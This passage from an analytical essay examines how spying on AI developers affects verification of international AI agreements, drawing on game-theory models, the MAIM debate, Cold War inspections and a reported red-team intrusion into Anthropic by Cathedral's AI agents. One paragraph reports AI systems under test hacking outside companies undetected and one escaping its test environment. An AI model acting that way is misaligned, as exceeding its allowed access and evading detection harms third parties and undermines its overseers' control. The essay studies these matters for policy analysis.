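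The *Nutshell* summary suggests that states could show good intentions by giving something up, for example by telling software makers about flaws that nobody else has found. A state caught monitoring could report the flaw it had used to get in. This would be a sacrifice if it had planned to use the flaw again, but a thief that had already stolen the model would lose much less.

Several weak pieces of evidence can together persuade A to hold back. Two independent signs that are each 1.5 times as likely under monitoring as under theft give a combined L of 2.25, which would be just enough. But a thief who planned to pass for a monitor would fake both, and the signs would no longer be independent.

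The example also assumes that the intruder came either to monitor or to steal, not both. If B's agency wanted to do both, proof that it had checked A's declarations would not rule out theft. A would need separate evidence about theft, such as a reliable record of everything that left the network.

### Arnold against Hendrycks and Khoja

In his AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem, Jason Ross Arnold expects espionage to make an AI rivalry more dangerous. He sees only "a fine line" between tracking a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get ahead. Each side would respond with secrecy and counterespionage, and perhaps with disinformation that understated its progress. A state might also strike first because it expected its rival to sabotage it. A government that expected sabotage could see an intruder in a data centre as the start of an attack.

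Arnold grants that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other some leeway to spy during the Cold War. But even then, some botched missions nearly led to dangerous escalation, and Arnold thinks it is an open question whether today's rivals would accept each other's spying.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to Arnold and several other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare to disrupt them, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say the race to superintelligence would create those dangers with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce the danger because states would discuss their red lines, escalate in steps and eventually supplement espionage with agreed verification.

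Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the spying would happen anyway. The NSA broke into Huawei long before anyone had proposed MAIM. But this also makes a discovered intruder more suspicious. If agencies steal whatever they can, A should start with a probability of theft above 30%. At 50%, A would hold back only if the evidence were at least five times as likely under monitoring as under theft.

Spying could also increase. If a country's security depended on watching a rival's developers, its agencies could ask for more money and take bigger risks. If they ran more operations, the rival would probably discover more of them. Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer Arnold's point that the observation MAIM requires would also help each side steal.

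Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal also needs rivals to interpret each other's actions correctly. They suggest that if other communication fails, a state can use early escalation to show a rival that it has crossed a line. But a rival that mistakes a sabotaged training run for a batch of bad chips will miss the warning, and one that mistakes a monitor for a saboteur will see a warning that nobody intended. Hendrycks and Khoja would also see belligerent intent in a state that fortified its AI projects while ignoring warnings and refusing transparency. But a state that has just found a foreign agent in its leading laboratory has an ordinary reason to fortify it, and may be unwilling to offer transparency to the government that sent the agent.

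Arnold's argument is less convincing on how a discovery would lead to a crisis. The essay names none of the botched missions it refers to, and by its own account they "almost" led to dangerous escalation. States have caught each other's spies many times without going to war.

### Do states react only to surprises?

One explanation for this calm is that governments already assume their rivals are spying on them. Buchanan writes, "All nations spy, and all nations know this." If A was 95% sure that B had broken into its developers' networks, A would learn little from finding an implant. On this view, a discovery does harm only when it is unexpected, for example because the spy was unusually well placed or came from a friendly country.

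Two American cases support this view. In June 2010, less than three months after the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the FBI arrested ten Russian agents, most of whom had lived in the country under false identities. Within two weeks, the two governments exchanged them for four prisoners held in Russia. The US Senate approved the treaty that December. In 2015, American officials discovered that hackers had copied records on more than 20 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect but said that American agencies would have done the same given the chance.

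News broke in early 1946 that Alan Nunn May had spied on the wartime atomic project for the Soviet Union, which had recently been an ally. Governments were then discussing international control of atomic energy. The surprise may have made Americans less willing to share control of the bomb, although the talks faced other serious obstacles, including Soviet resistance to inspections.

Even expected spying can cause a crisis if the public sees it. In February 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing by more than four months. American officials said that other Chinese balloons had crossed US territory in earlier years without causing a public dispute. The Pentagon later judged that this one had not collected intelligence over the country. The downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 also caused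 a crisis, although Moscow had known about the flights for years.

A state's reaction to spying also depends on what the spies take. The United States was fairly relaxed about the loss of government records, but it treated the theft of company secrets as a crime. In 2014, a year before Clapper's remark, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and stealing trade secrets. AI developers hold many trade secrets, so spying on one to check a treaty would probably draw the less tolerant response. If stolen AI secrets could also decide a military contest, past reactions may be a poor guide to how states would behave.

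### Cathedral and Anthropic

An intruder and its target can disagree about how to interpret an intrusion even when both are private companies in the same country. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, a security start-up, in 2026. That October, Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the test took place under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding security weaknesses. The agents exploited flaws in business software supplied to Anthropic by other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

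The table combines these reports with 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s original story.

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty** | The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| **Access** | The agents reached sensitive internal data | They reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no customer conversations, source code or weights |
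| **Conduct** | Cathedral took the minimum data needed | Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done |
| **Importance** | A wake-up call for every American company | Cathedral exaggerated the risk to national security |

Many of these statements can be true together. A suspicious company might see the days of failed attacks as a determined attempt to reach its models, while a calmer one might see a tester starting with the obvious targets. Cathedral's Slack access is also ambiguous, because a tester may need to open a few messages to prove that a flaw is serious. An outsider can't judge whether Cathedral took only the minimum without knowing how many it opened.

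Both companies also had a commercial interest in their version. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits if people worry about AI developers' defences, while Anthropic benefits if its customers do not. 凤凰网 reports that Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Post*. Stamos concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

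Cathedral's government connections gave Anthropic more reason for suspicion. Three federal agencies had recently hired the start-up, and its co-founder Gavin Kliger used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026 because the company would not allow the use of its models in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Yildirim notes that Kliger was reportedly involved in that dispute. None of this shows that anyone in government asked for the test. People familiar with Cathedral's thinking said it wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading AI developers.

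The comparison with states is limited. Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for weaknesses, and Cathedral identified itself and handed over its findings, which a foreign intelligence service would not do. The companies argued about how far Cathedral had gone and how much it mattered, but Anthropic did not accuse Cathedral of stealing its models for a rival. American courts could settle a dispute between the two companies, whereas no court has comparable power over two hostile governments. Anthropic also had more information about the intrusion than a government facing an anonymous intruder usually would. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

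### Why private developers complicate the signal

In the earlier example, state A suffers the theft, judges the evidence and faces the consequences if it retaliates by mistake. In reality, a private developer suffers much of the loss from a theft, its government decides how to respond, and the whole country faces the consequences if an agreement collapses.

A developer and its government can agree on every fact about a discovered operation and still want opposite responses. Suppose the developer loses 100 if the government ignores a thief, but nothing if the government retaliates against a monitor. The developer would want retaliation however small the chance of theft. If the government counts either mistake as a loss of 100, it would retaliate only if theft was more likely than monitoring.

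The developer also controls most of the evidence. It holds the logs of what the intruder opened, and its engineers decide what to hand over and how to describe it. A company embarrassed by its weak security might prefer to blame a skilled foreign agency, since customers may forgive a breach by professional spies more readily than one caused by a stolen password. A company that had broken the agreement would have a stronger reason to mislead its government. The intruder might have proof of the violation, and officials might dismiss that proof as an excuse if they regarded the intruder as a thief.

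A company may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did after the 2023 intrusion into its internal forum. But a company may have to disclose an intrusion that its government would rather handle in private, and the balloon case suggests that publicity can turn a tolerable operation into a crisis. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have generally had four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they decide it is important to investors, unless the US attorney general grants a delay for national security or public safety.

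The responding government has interests beyond the truth. One that wants to save the agreement may accept a weak explanation, while one that wants to leave it may treat an ordinary monitor as a thief. A government may also avoid condemning a method its own agencies use. Tangermann reports that after the Cathedral test, a senior US official told the *Post* that China might soon be able to do the same. This was a reasonable worry about Anthropic's security, but it was not evidence that China had broken in.

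The people who carry out an operation may have different aims from those who ordered it. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, alleging that the company sometimes hacked targets on request and sometimes on its own initiative, then sold the stolen data to Chinese security agencies. If a government hired such a contractor to check treaty compliance, the contractor might also copy a developer's research and look for a buyer. The government could then truthfully say it had ordered only monitoring.

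Chinese and American companies also have different relationships with their governments. Arnold notes that leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to the state and must help it when it asks. An American official who finds a Chinese intruder may therefore assume that anything it copied will reach Chinese developers. Chinese officials cannot easily check American officials' assurances that they keep stolen secrets from American companies.

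Some intruders may not be working for any government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026) reports that AI systems Anthropic was testing hacked into three outside companies, undetected, earlier in the year. A little over a week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test environment and broken into another technology company. If a system like these broke into a Chinese developer's network, investigators there might trace the intrusion to an American AI company and assume it was spying for Washington. US officials could honestly deny involvement, but Beijing would have heard similar denials before. After enough real accidents, a spy who was caught could also claim that the intrusion was accidental.

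## How leakage and false alarms weaken an agreement

An agreement can fail even if both sides comply. Monitoring may leak a developer's methods to its rival, or a government may withdraw because it mistakes a spy checking compliance for a thief. Closer monitoring deters more cheating but tends to worsen both problems. Game theory gives some idea of how much leakage and how many false alarms an agreement could survive.

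### Coe and Vaynman's two requirements

Two states that arm against each other often end up about as secure as they were before, but poorer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why such states so seldom agree to stop. Their model has an arming state, which might build a new weapon, and a monitoring state, which wants to prevent this. The two are bargaining over some dispute, and a state that would do better in a conflict can demand more. Each round has four steps:

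1. The monitoring state either offers a settlement or acts against its rival with sanctions, an attack or an arms build-up of its own. Acting ends the game.
2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it secretly decides whether to pay for an attempt to build the weapon. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone learns of a success.
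4. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state still detects it with probability τ.

If the arming state stays closed, τ depends on what the other side's spies, intercepts and satellites can detect. Letting in inspectors raises τ. In this model, monitors can miss a violation, but they never report one that did not happen.

In a deal, the arming state gives up the weapon and gets a better settlement in return. It will keep its word only if

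δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

S is the total benefit of the deal, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the weapon than under punishment, c is the cost of an attempt, and δ is the weight on the next round. The expression in square brackets is the chance that an attempt is discovered, either because it works or because monitors notice it. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting minimum value of τ the transparency requirement.

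For example, if δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 5 and c = 0.2, monitors must detect at least 20% of failed attempts. If λ doubles and nothing else changes, they must detect 72%. Stolen research could have a similar effect. If one state's spies steal AI methods while monitoring a rival, that state could break out faster, so the rival would have to watch it more closely. Only one side can arm in the published model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

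The other condition, the security requirement, puts a maximum on τ. Inspectors looking for a weapon may also learn how to attack the base or how weak the rest of the army is. If they learn too much, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, so the arming state will not let them in.

A deal is possible only if the minimum τ needed to deter cheating is no higher than the maximum that is safe. Suppose deterrence requires a τ of at least 60%. Suppose also that each percentage point of detection gives the monitoring state an advantage worth 0.1 in a conflict, and that it would break the deal once its advantage passed 4. Then τ cannot safely exceed 40%, so no level of monitoring works. At 50%, for example, monitoring would be too weak to deter cheating and too revealing to be safe. If a better inspection method halved the advantage per point, the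 maximum would rise to 80%, and any level from 60% to 80% would work.

If monitoring revealed only violations, some deal would always be possible, even for a decisive weapon that a state could build quickly. Coe and Vaynman therefore blame the failure of arms control on the other secrets that monitoring exposes. They test this on three periods of rivalry, including Iraq's dispute with inspectors after the Gulf War.

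Inspections are likely to be less risky in a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the sites and few military secrets are nearby. AI fits this description badly. The leading American developers are civilian companies in a country with a free press, but their most valuable secrets are on the machines an inspector would need to examine.

A state's secrecy also may not mean that it is cheating. In the model, when there is no deal, the arming state stays closed even though everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

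In the model, spying only determines how much can be detected without the arming state's cooperation. A deal does not change the amount of spying in the model, but an AI agreement might well increase it.

### Technology that improves monitoring and spying together

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that using better sensors and software to meet the transparency requirement does not always make arms control easier, because a state can use the same information to check an agreement and to gain a military advantage. The effect of a new technology depends on how much it improves unilateral monitoring, how well it lets states show that they control the information collected, and how it affects concealment.

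If satellites or spies become good enough on their own, a deal may need no inspectors. If the monitored state can confirm what an instrument records, it can safely allow more monitoring, which raises the upper limit of the range of workable deals. If concealment improves, monitors need more access to achieve the same τ.

An AI program that searches power records might let monitors detect an undeclared training run without visiting the site. They might also use it to infer when a developer will finish its next model, and the developer could use a similar program to disguise its power use. Whether AI helps arms control overall therefore depends on which of these effects is largest.

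### Leakage in a repeated game

The earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma can show how leakage changes a state's incentives. As before, each state scores 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a lone cheat scores 5 and its victim 0. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose again that a detected violation leads to permanent racing.

At these values, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and permanent racing is worth 10. A party that cheats gains 2 immediately, but if its rival detects the violation, the cheating party loses 20 from the next round onwards. With a detection probability of q per round, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 × q = 18q. Restraint holds if 18q is at least 2, so q must be at least 1/9, or about 11%.

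Now suppose that monitoring costs each side k per round in leaked secrets, but only while both show restraint. Cheating then gains 2 + k at once, and the future loss shrinks to 10(2 − k). Restraint holds if

q ≥ (2 + k) / [9(2 − k)].

| Leakage per round (k) | Detection needed per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 19% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 78% |
| 2 | No level is enough |

When k is 2, restraint is worth only 1 per round, the same as racing, so the threat of a race deters nobody. The agreement becomes impossible before k reaches 2, because it already requires certain detection when k is 1.6.

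These thresholds assume that a state stops losing secrets when it starts to cheat, perhaps because it shuts the monitors out. If the spies stay in place until they notice the violation, the thresholds fall to 22% for k = 1 and 44% for k = 1.5. For k = 2, no level is enough in either case.

So far, k has been independent of q, but a spy who reads more files will usually find more violations and more secrets. In the next table, leakage is therefore proportional to detection.

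| Leakage per round | Detection rates that sustain restraint |
|---|---|
| None | 11% to 100% |
| 2q | About 15% to 74% |
| 3q | About 22% to 33% |
| 4q | None |

With leakage of 2q, a detection rate of 10% is too low to deter cheating. A rate of 80% fails because it leaks 1.6 per round, which leaves the agreement worth so little that only a 100% detection rate would protect it. Coe and Vaynman's result is similar, but in their model too much openness tempts the monitoring state to exploit what it learns, whereas here the monitored state decides that the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

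Both states do best at the lower end of the range. Restraint is worth 2.7 per round to each at 15% detection, but only 1.5 at 74%. They would therefore want the least monitoring that deters cheating, plus some margin in case they have overestimated their spies. With leakage of 3q, the range is only 11 percentage points wide, which leaves little room for error.

### Theft that would happen anyway

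Much of the theft described earlier took place without any agreement on AI development. If such theft would continue at the same rate whatever the states did, all four payoffs would fall by k, to 3 − k, 5 − k, 1 − k and −k. Cheating would still gain 2 at once and risk 20 later, so the threshold would stay at 11% however large k is.

Only leakage that the agreement adds can weaken it. Suppose each state would lose 2 per round to spies without an agreement and 2.5 with one. The formula should use the difference of 0.5, for which 19% detection is enough to sustain the agreement. A negotiator who used the full 2.5 would wrongly conclude that no agreement could last. This result supports Baker and colleagues' observation that states already live with national spying.

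An agreement might even reduce theft. States may steal more from each other in a race, or agreed inspections may replace some hacking. If restraint saved each side 0.5 per round in stolen secrets, the threshold would fall to about 7%.

But an agreement could also add a lot of leakage. If agencies ran more operations to check compliance, some of the extra staff would come across research notes. Inspectors would also visit places that foreign officials had never entered.

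The game also treats leakage as a loss to both sides, although one side's loss is often the other's gain. For two similar states, k should be what each loses minus what it gains from its own spying. If they steal equally useful secrets from each other, the net loss could be close to zero, unless the shared methods make everyone's AI more dangerous.

Suppose monitoring leaves the leader worse off by a net 1.5 per round and the laggard better off by a net 1. The laggard would keep the agreement even if the leader caught only 4% of its violations, while the leader would keep it only if the laggard caught at least 78% of the leader's violations. But watching the leader that closely probably causes the leakage. Such an agreement is more likely to fail because the leader leaves than because the laggard cheats, so the leader has more reason to insist on monitoring methods that reveal little.

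### What false alarms cost

False alarms weaken an agreement even when spies take nothing. As the earlier example of retaliation showed, a government may respond harshly to an intruder that was probably monitoring. Set k back to 0, and let f be the chance per round that one side mistakes spying for defection and ends the agreement. Let q be the total chance of a breakdown in a round when one side cheats, whether from a detected violation or from a false alarm. Restraint now requires

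q ≥ 1/9 + 2f.

False alarms weaken the deterrent against cheating in two ways. A state that keeps its word still faces a breakdown with probability f, so cheating raises that probability by only q − f. An agreement that may collapse by accident is also worth less, so a state has less to lose by cheating on it.

| False alarms per round (f) | Breakdown chance needed when a state cheats (q) | Value of restraint | Chance that an honest agreement lasts ten rounds |
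|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 30 | 100% |
| 5% | 21% | 23.8 | 60% |
| 10% | 31% | 20.5 | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 17.1 | 11% |

Modest rates of discovery and error are enough to produce a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose each state finds a foreign intruder in one round out of five and misreads one discovery in four. Each then has a 5% chance per round of raising a false alarm, and the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

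Leakage and false alarms make each other worse. Leakage alone (k = 1) requires a q of 33%, and false alarms alone (f = 5%) require 21%. Together they require 53%, because leakage reduces the benefits of restraint, which makes an accidental breakdown easier to risk.

More spying could raise q, leakage (k) and false alarms (f) together. If k is twice q and f is one tenth of q, the workable range shrinks from 15–74% to about 26–43%.

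The states could soften the punishment, for example by racing for only five rounds after a breakdown and then returning to restraint. With f at 5%, this would raise the value of restraint from 23.8 to 26.9, because a mistake would no longer end restraint permanently. But it would also weaken the threat, so the required q would rise from 21% to 37%. A softer punishment is therefore most useful to states that can detect real violations fairly well but sometimes misread what they find.

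### The limits of the example

The game's percentages depend on invented payoffs and should not guide a real treaty. Its q is a chance per round, and a round could be a month or a year. An 11% chance of catching a violation each year deters much less than an 11% chance each month.

A detection rate that deters cheating may not protect a state whose rival cheats anyway. At a rate of 11%, the cheating would go unnoticed for about nine rounds on average. In the game, racing then resumes on equal terms, but nine rounds of secret AI research could give the cheating state a lasting lead or even end the contest.

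*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause their most advanced AI work when one, the follower, is about six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader has to detect the violation before then. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of detection within those 12 months is enough to deter the follower. A follower that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of catching up undetected.

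Each country's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. After 24 months of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader would therefore have to monitor more and more intensively until monitoring cost more than the agreement was worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement.

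Gan's monitoring costs cover resources such as staff and equipment but leave out leaked secrets. Leakage would probably make the problem worse by adding to the cost of monitoring and helping the follower catch up. In Gan's calculations for a leader that pauses alone, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Spying that sped up absorption would shorten the catch-up time. Gan also assumes that every reported violation is true, and notes that false findings could make cooperation harder.

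The value of monitoring also depends on how dangerous AI is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that either race or keep pace with progress in safety. Each firm sees its rival's public AI models immediately but learns about internal ones only after a delay. Restraint cannot be sustained when the risk of disaster is low, however short the delay, but it can survive any delay when the risk is high. Monitoring matters at intermediate levels of risk, where restraint works only if the delay is short enough. A spy inside a developer could shorten the delay by reporting on its internal models.

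### What race models say about stolen knowledge

Other models show how information affects a race with no agreement. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential one in 2016. In that model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on it, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the higher its s, the more likely it is to avoid disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning, but it also encourages the others to cut theirs.

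In a model of two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ. Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by keeping its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader will set s at Δ/e.

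With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If spies shorten the lead to 0.2, the risk rises to 75%. If discovering those spies also raises enmity to 1, the risk reaches 80%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that risk increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. On this model, espionage seems harmful because it shortens the leader's lead, increases hostility and reveals how close the race is.

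A lead encourages caution only if the leader knows about it. A leader with no information about its rivals might assume they are level with it and cut safety unnecessarily. In principle, rivals could publish their results but keep their methods secret, which would reveal the size of the lead without helping anyone catch up. But a laggard might exaggerate its progress, so the leader might need spies to check.

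*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information about rivals can raise or lower risk. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. A spy who reports only on progress could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how large a gap the spy reports.

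Stealing methods has a more predictable effect, because it brings the laggard closer to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Stolen research could let it catch up and then use the technology.

Falling behind can also encourage recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous choice. This suggests that telling a laggard how far behind it is could be dangerous, and that helping it catch up might make it less reckless. However, a laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, since its players have no safety staff, voters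 or armies to consider.

A more basic limitation of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model for judging monitoring is that it is static, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*. Each team chooses only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then slow down too.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that keep developing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, and if the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news generally helps, but Fudenberg and Koh call it "double-edged" when each firm suspects that the other might never stop, because a firm that expects to hear quickly about its rival's decision can wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an outcome in which both firms stop immediately, and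 it takes a larger improvement to restore it.

The models differ on whether knowing about a rival's progress is dangerous, but none gives much reason to welcome the theft of methods. The best argument for tolerating theft is that it might keep a desperate laggard from taking risks. A leading state could pursue that goal more safely by sharing safety research, which would not shorten its lead as much.

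### Daley's feedback loop

The models above mostly hold the demand for monitoring fixed, but governments may ask for more as negotiations continue. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes how fear of spying could increase those demands. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Such an agreement would mainly give warning, so it would appeal most to states that do not expect a lead to last, which might include even the leader if theft persisted.

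The inspected state worries about what else the records might reveal. Even simple totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of failures could show how reliable the country's chips are. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. The inspected state therefore plans for the most damaging disclosure and restricts access.

The monitoring state is then less certain that its rival is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can present every possible way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. To win their support, the government asks for more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Better analytical tools do not necessarily help, because they reveal secrets as well as violations. Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

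In the repeated game, this could ruin a workable deal. Suppose the real leakage is 2q, so any detection rate from 15% to 74% would sustain restraint, and the two sides plan for 30%. The inspected state fears future analysis and assumes leakage of 3q, so it will accept only 22% to 33%, which still includes the planned rate. If opponents in the monitoring state then insist on 40%, no detection rate satisfies both governments, even though 30% would have sustained restraint.

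Espionage can speed up the loop. A government that cannot get enough access through inspections may send more spies to make up the difference. If the rival catches one, it has a new reason to restrict access, which would leave the first government with even less information.

Daley does not estimate how strongly governments would react at each step, and the loop need not end in failure. If one side asks for ten extra inspections and each later demand is half the previous one, the total levels off at 20. If each demand is larger than the last, the talks will probably collapse. Daley recommends that the two sides jointly test what each monitoring method detects and what it leaks before their negotiating positions harden. Good test results could stop the inspected state from assuming the worst, and would make it harder for opponents to invent new doubts whenever a deal was close.

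## Past arms inspections mixed with espionage

Governments accused arms inspectors of spying long before anyone proposed inspecting AI developers. Iraq's accusation in the 1990s was partly true. In other cases, the inspected government had reason to be suspicious but little proof, and sometimes it also had something to hide.

| Case | What the observer collected | Other uses, real or feared | Reaction of the observed state | Outcome |
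|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | Nothing, since the offer failed | Choosing bombing targets | The Soviet Union called it spying | No agreement |
| U-2 flights, 1956–60 | Photographs of airfields, missile sites and nuclear plants | Choosing bombing targets | The Soviet Union protested, then shot a plane down | A summit collapsed and test-ban talks stalled |
| Test-ban inspections, 1963 | Nothing, since the two sides could not agree on a number | Seeing unrelated military sites | The Soviet Union offered three visits a year | A treaty that left out underground tests |
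| Iraq, 1991–98 | Documents, samples, camera footage, radio traffic | Listening to the army, helping to overthrow Saddam Hussein | Iraq obstructed visits, then stopped cooperating | Nearly four years without inspections |
| Iran's nuclear archive, 2018 | About half a tonne of papers and discs | Israel's campaign against the 2015 nuclear deal | Iran called the documents fake | Inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites |
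| Iran and the IAEA, 2025–26 | Records of uranium and equipment | Choosing bombing targets, according to Iran | Iran suspended cooperation | No access to the bombed sites as of November 2026 |

### Overflights

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph the bases. The proposal, known as Open Skies, was meant to reassure each side that the other wasn't preparing a surprise attack. It did not limit any weapons. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that the proposal was a scheme for spying.

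Khrushchev's objection had merit, because the exchange would have taught the Americans far more than the Soviets, including where to send their bombers. Soviet officials could already buy maps and aerial photographs of much of the United States, while American planners still relied on captured German wartime photographs for parts of the Soviet Union. Eight months before proposing the exchange, Eisenhower had approved the U-2, a spy plane that could take aerial photographs without Soviet permission.

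American officials had similar worries about foreign inspectors. In a 1951 report cited by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. It therefore recommended limiting inspections, even though it saw no other way to ensure Soviet compliance.

The U-2 first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956, and the CIA flew about two dozen missions over the country in the next four years. The photographs showed that the Soviet air force had far fewer long-range bombers than the US Air Force had feared, which helped Eisenhower resist demands for a larger build-up. They also helped American war planners choose better targets. Soviet radar tracked the planes from the start, and Moscow sent a diplomatic protest within a week, but Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach them.

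On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. The US government said a weather research plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev let the story circulate for a few days before announcing that the Soviets had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. When the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Paris on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded an apology and the punishment of those responsible. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but refused to apologise, and the summit ended before the leaders got to its agenda.

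Nuclear testing was an important item on that agenda. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had informally stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. By the end of March 1960 they had agreed on an outline, and they expected their leaders to settle the number of inspections in Paris. Negotiators kept meeting after the summit failed but made little progress, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

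The shootdown wrecked the summit, but its effect on the test ban is harder to judge. The two sides also disagreed over Berlin, Eisenhower had only months left in office, and powerful officials in Washington opposed a ban. The two governments had negotiated for a year and a half even though both knew about the flights. Satellites soon replaced the U-2 over the Soviet Union, and later treaties protected the satellites from interference.

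### Three inspections or seven

Inspections were still the main obstacle when the talks came close to success again. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Monitors needed the visits because they could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs alone. A foreign team would have visited the site of a suspicious tremor to look for signs of a test, and might have seen things unrelated to testing on the way.

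Seven inspections would have been more likely than three to catch a secret test, though neither number would have given certainty. Suppose 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a secret test, three visits would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If five were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 28% with three visits and 55% with seven. Real inspectors could do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, or worse if they reached the right place and found nothing.

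The calculation doesn't establish whether 28% is enough. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. His example, which draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but the science could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

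Khrushchev's fear of spying seems to have been real. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States that July, recalled him comparing an inspector to a mouse that could not be expected to leave cheese alone. But Khrushchev had already accepted some risk of espionage by offering three visits, and it is not clear that four more would have been intolerable. He also told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed the Americans would agree to it, and that the American demand for more had made him look foolish. Pride and a misunderstanding may have mattered as much as the need to protect secrets.

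The treaty signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect without entering the other's territory. It left out underground tests, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years. States negotiating over AI could make a similar compromise by limiting the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and leaving research methods unrestricted.

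### Iraq and UNSCOM

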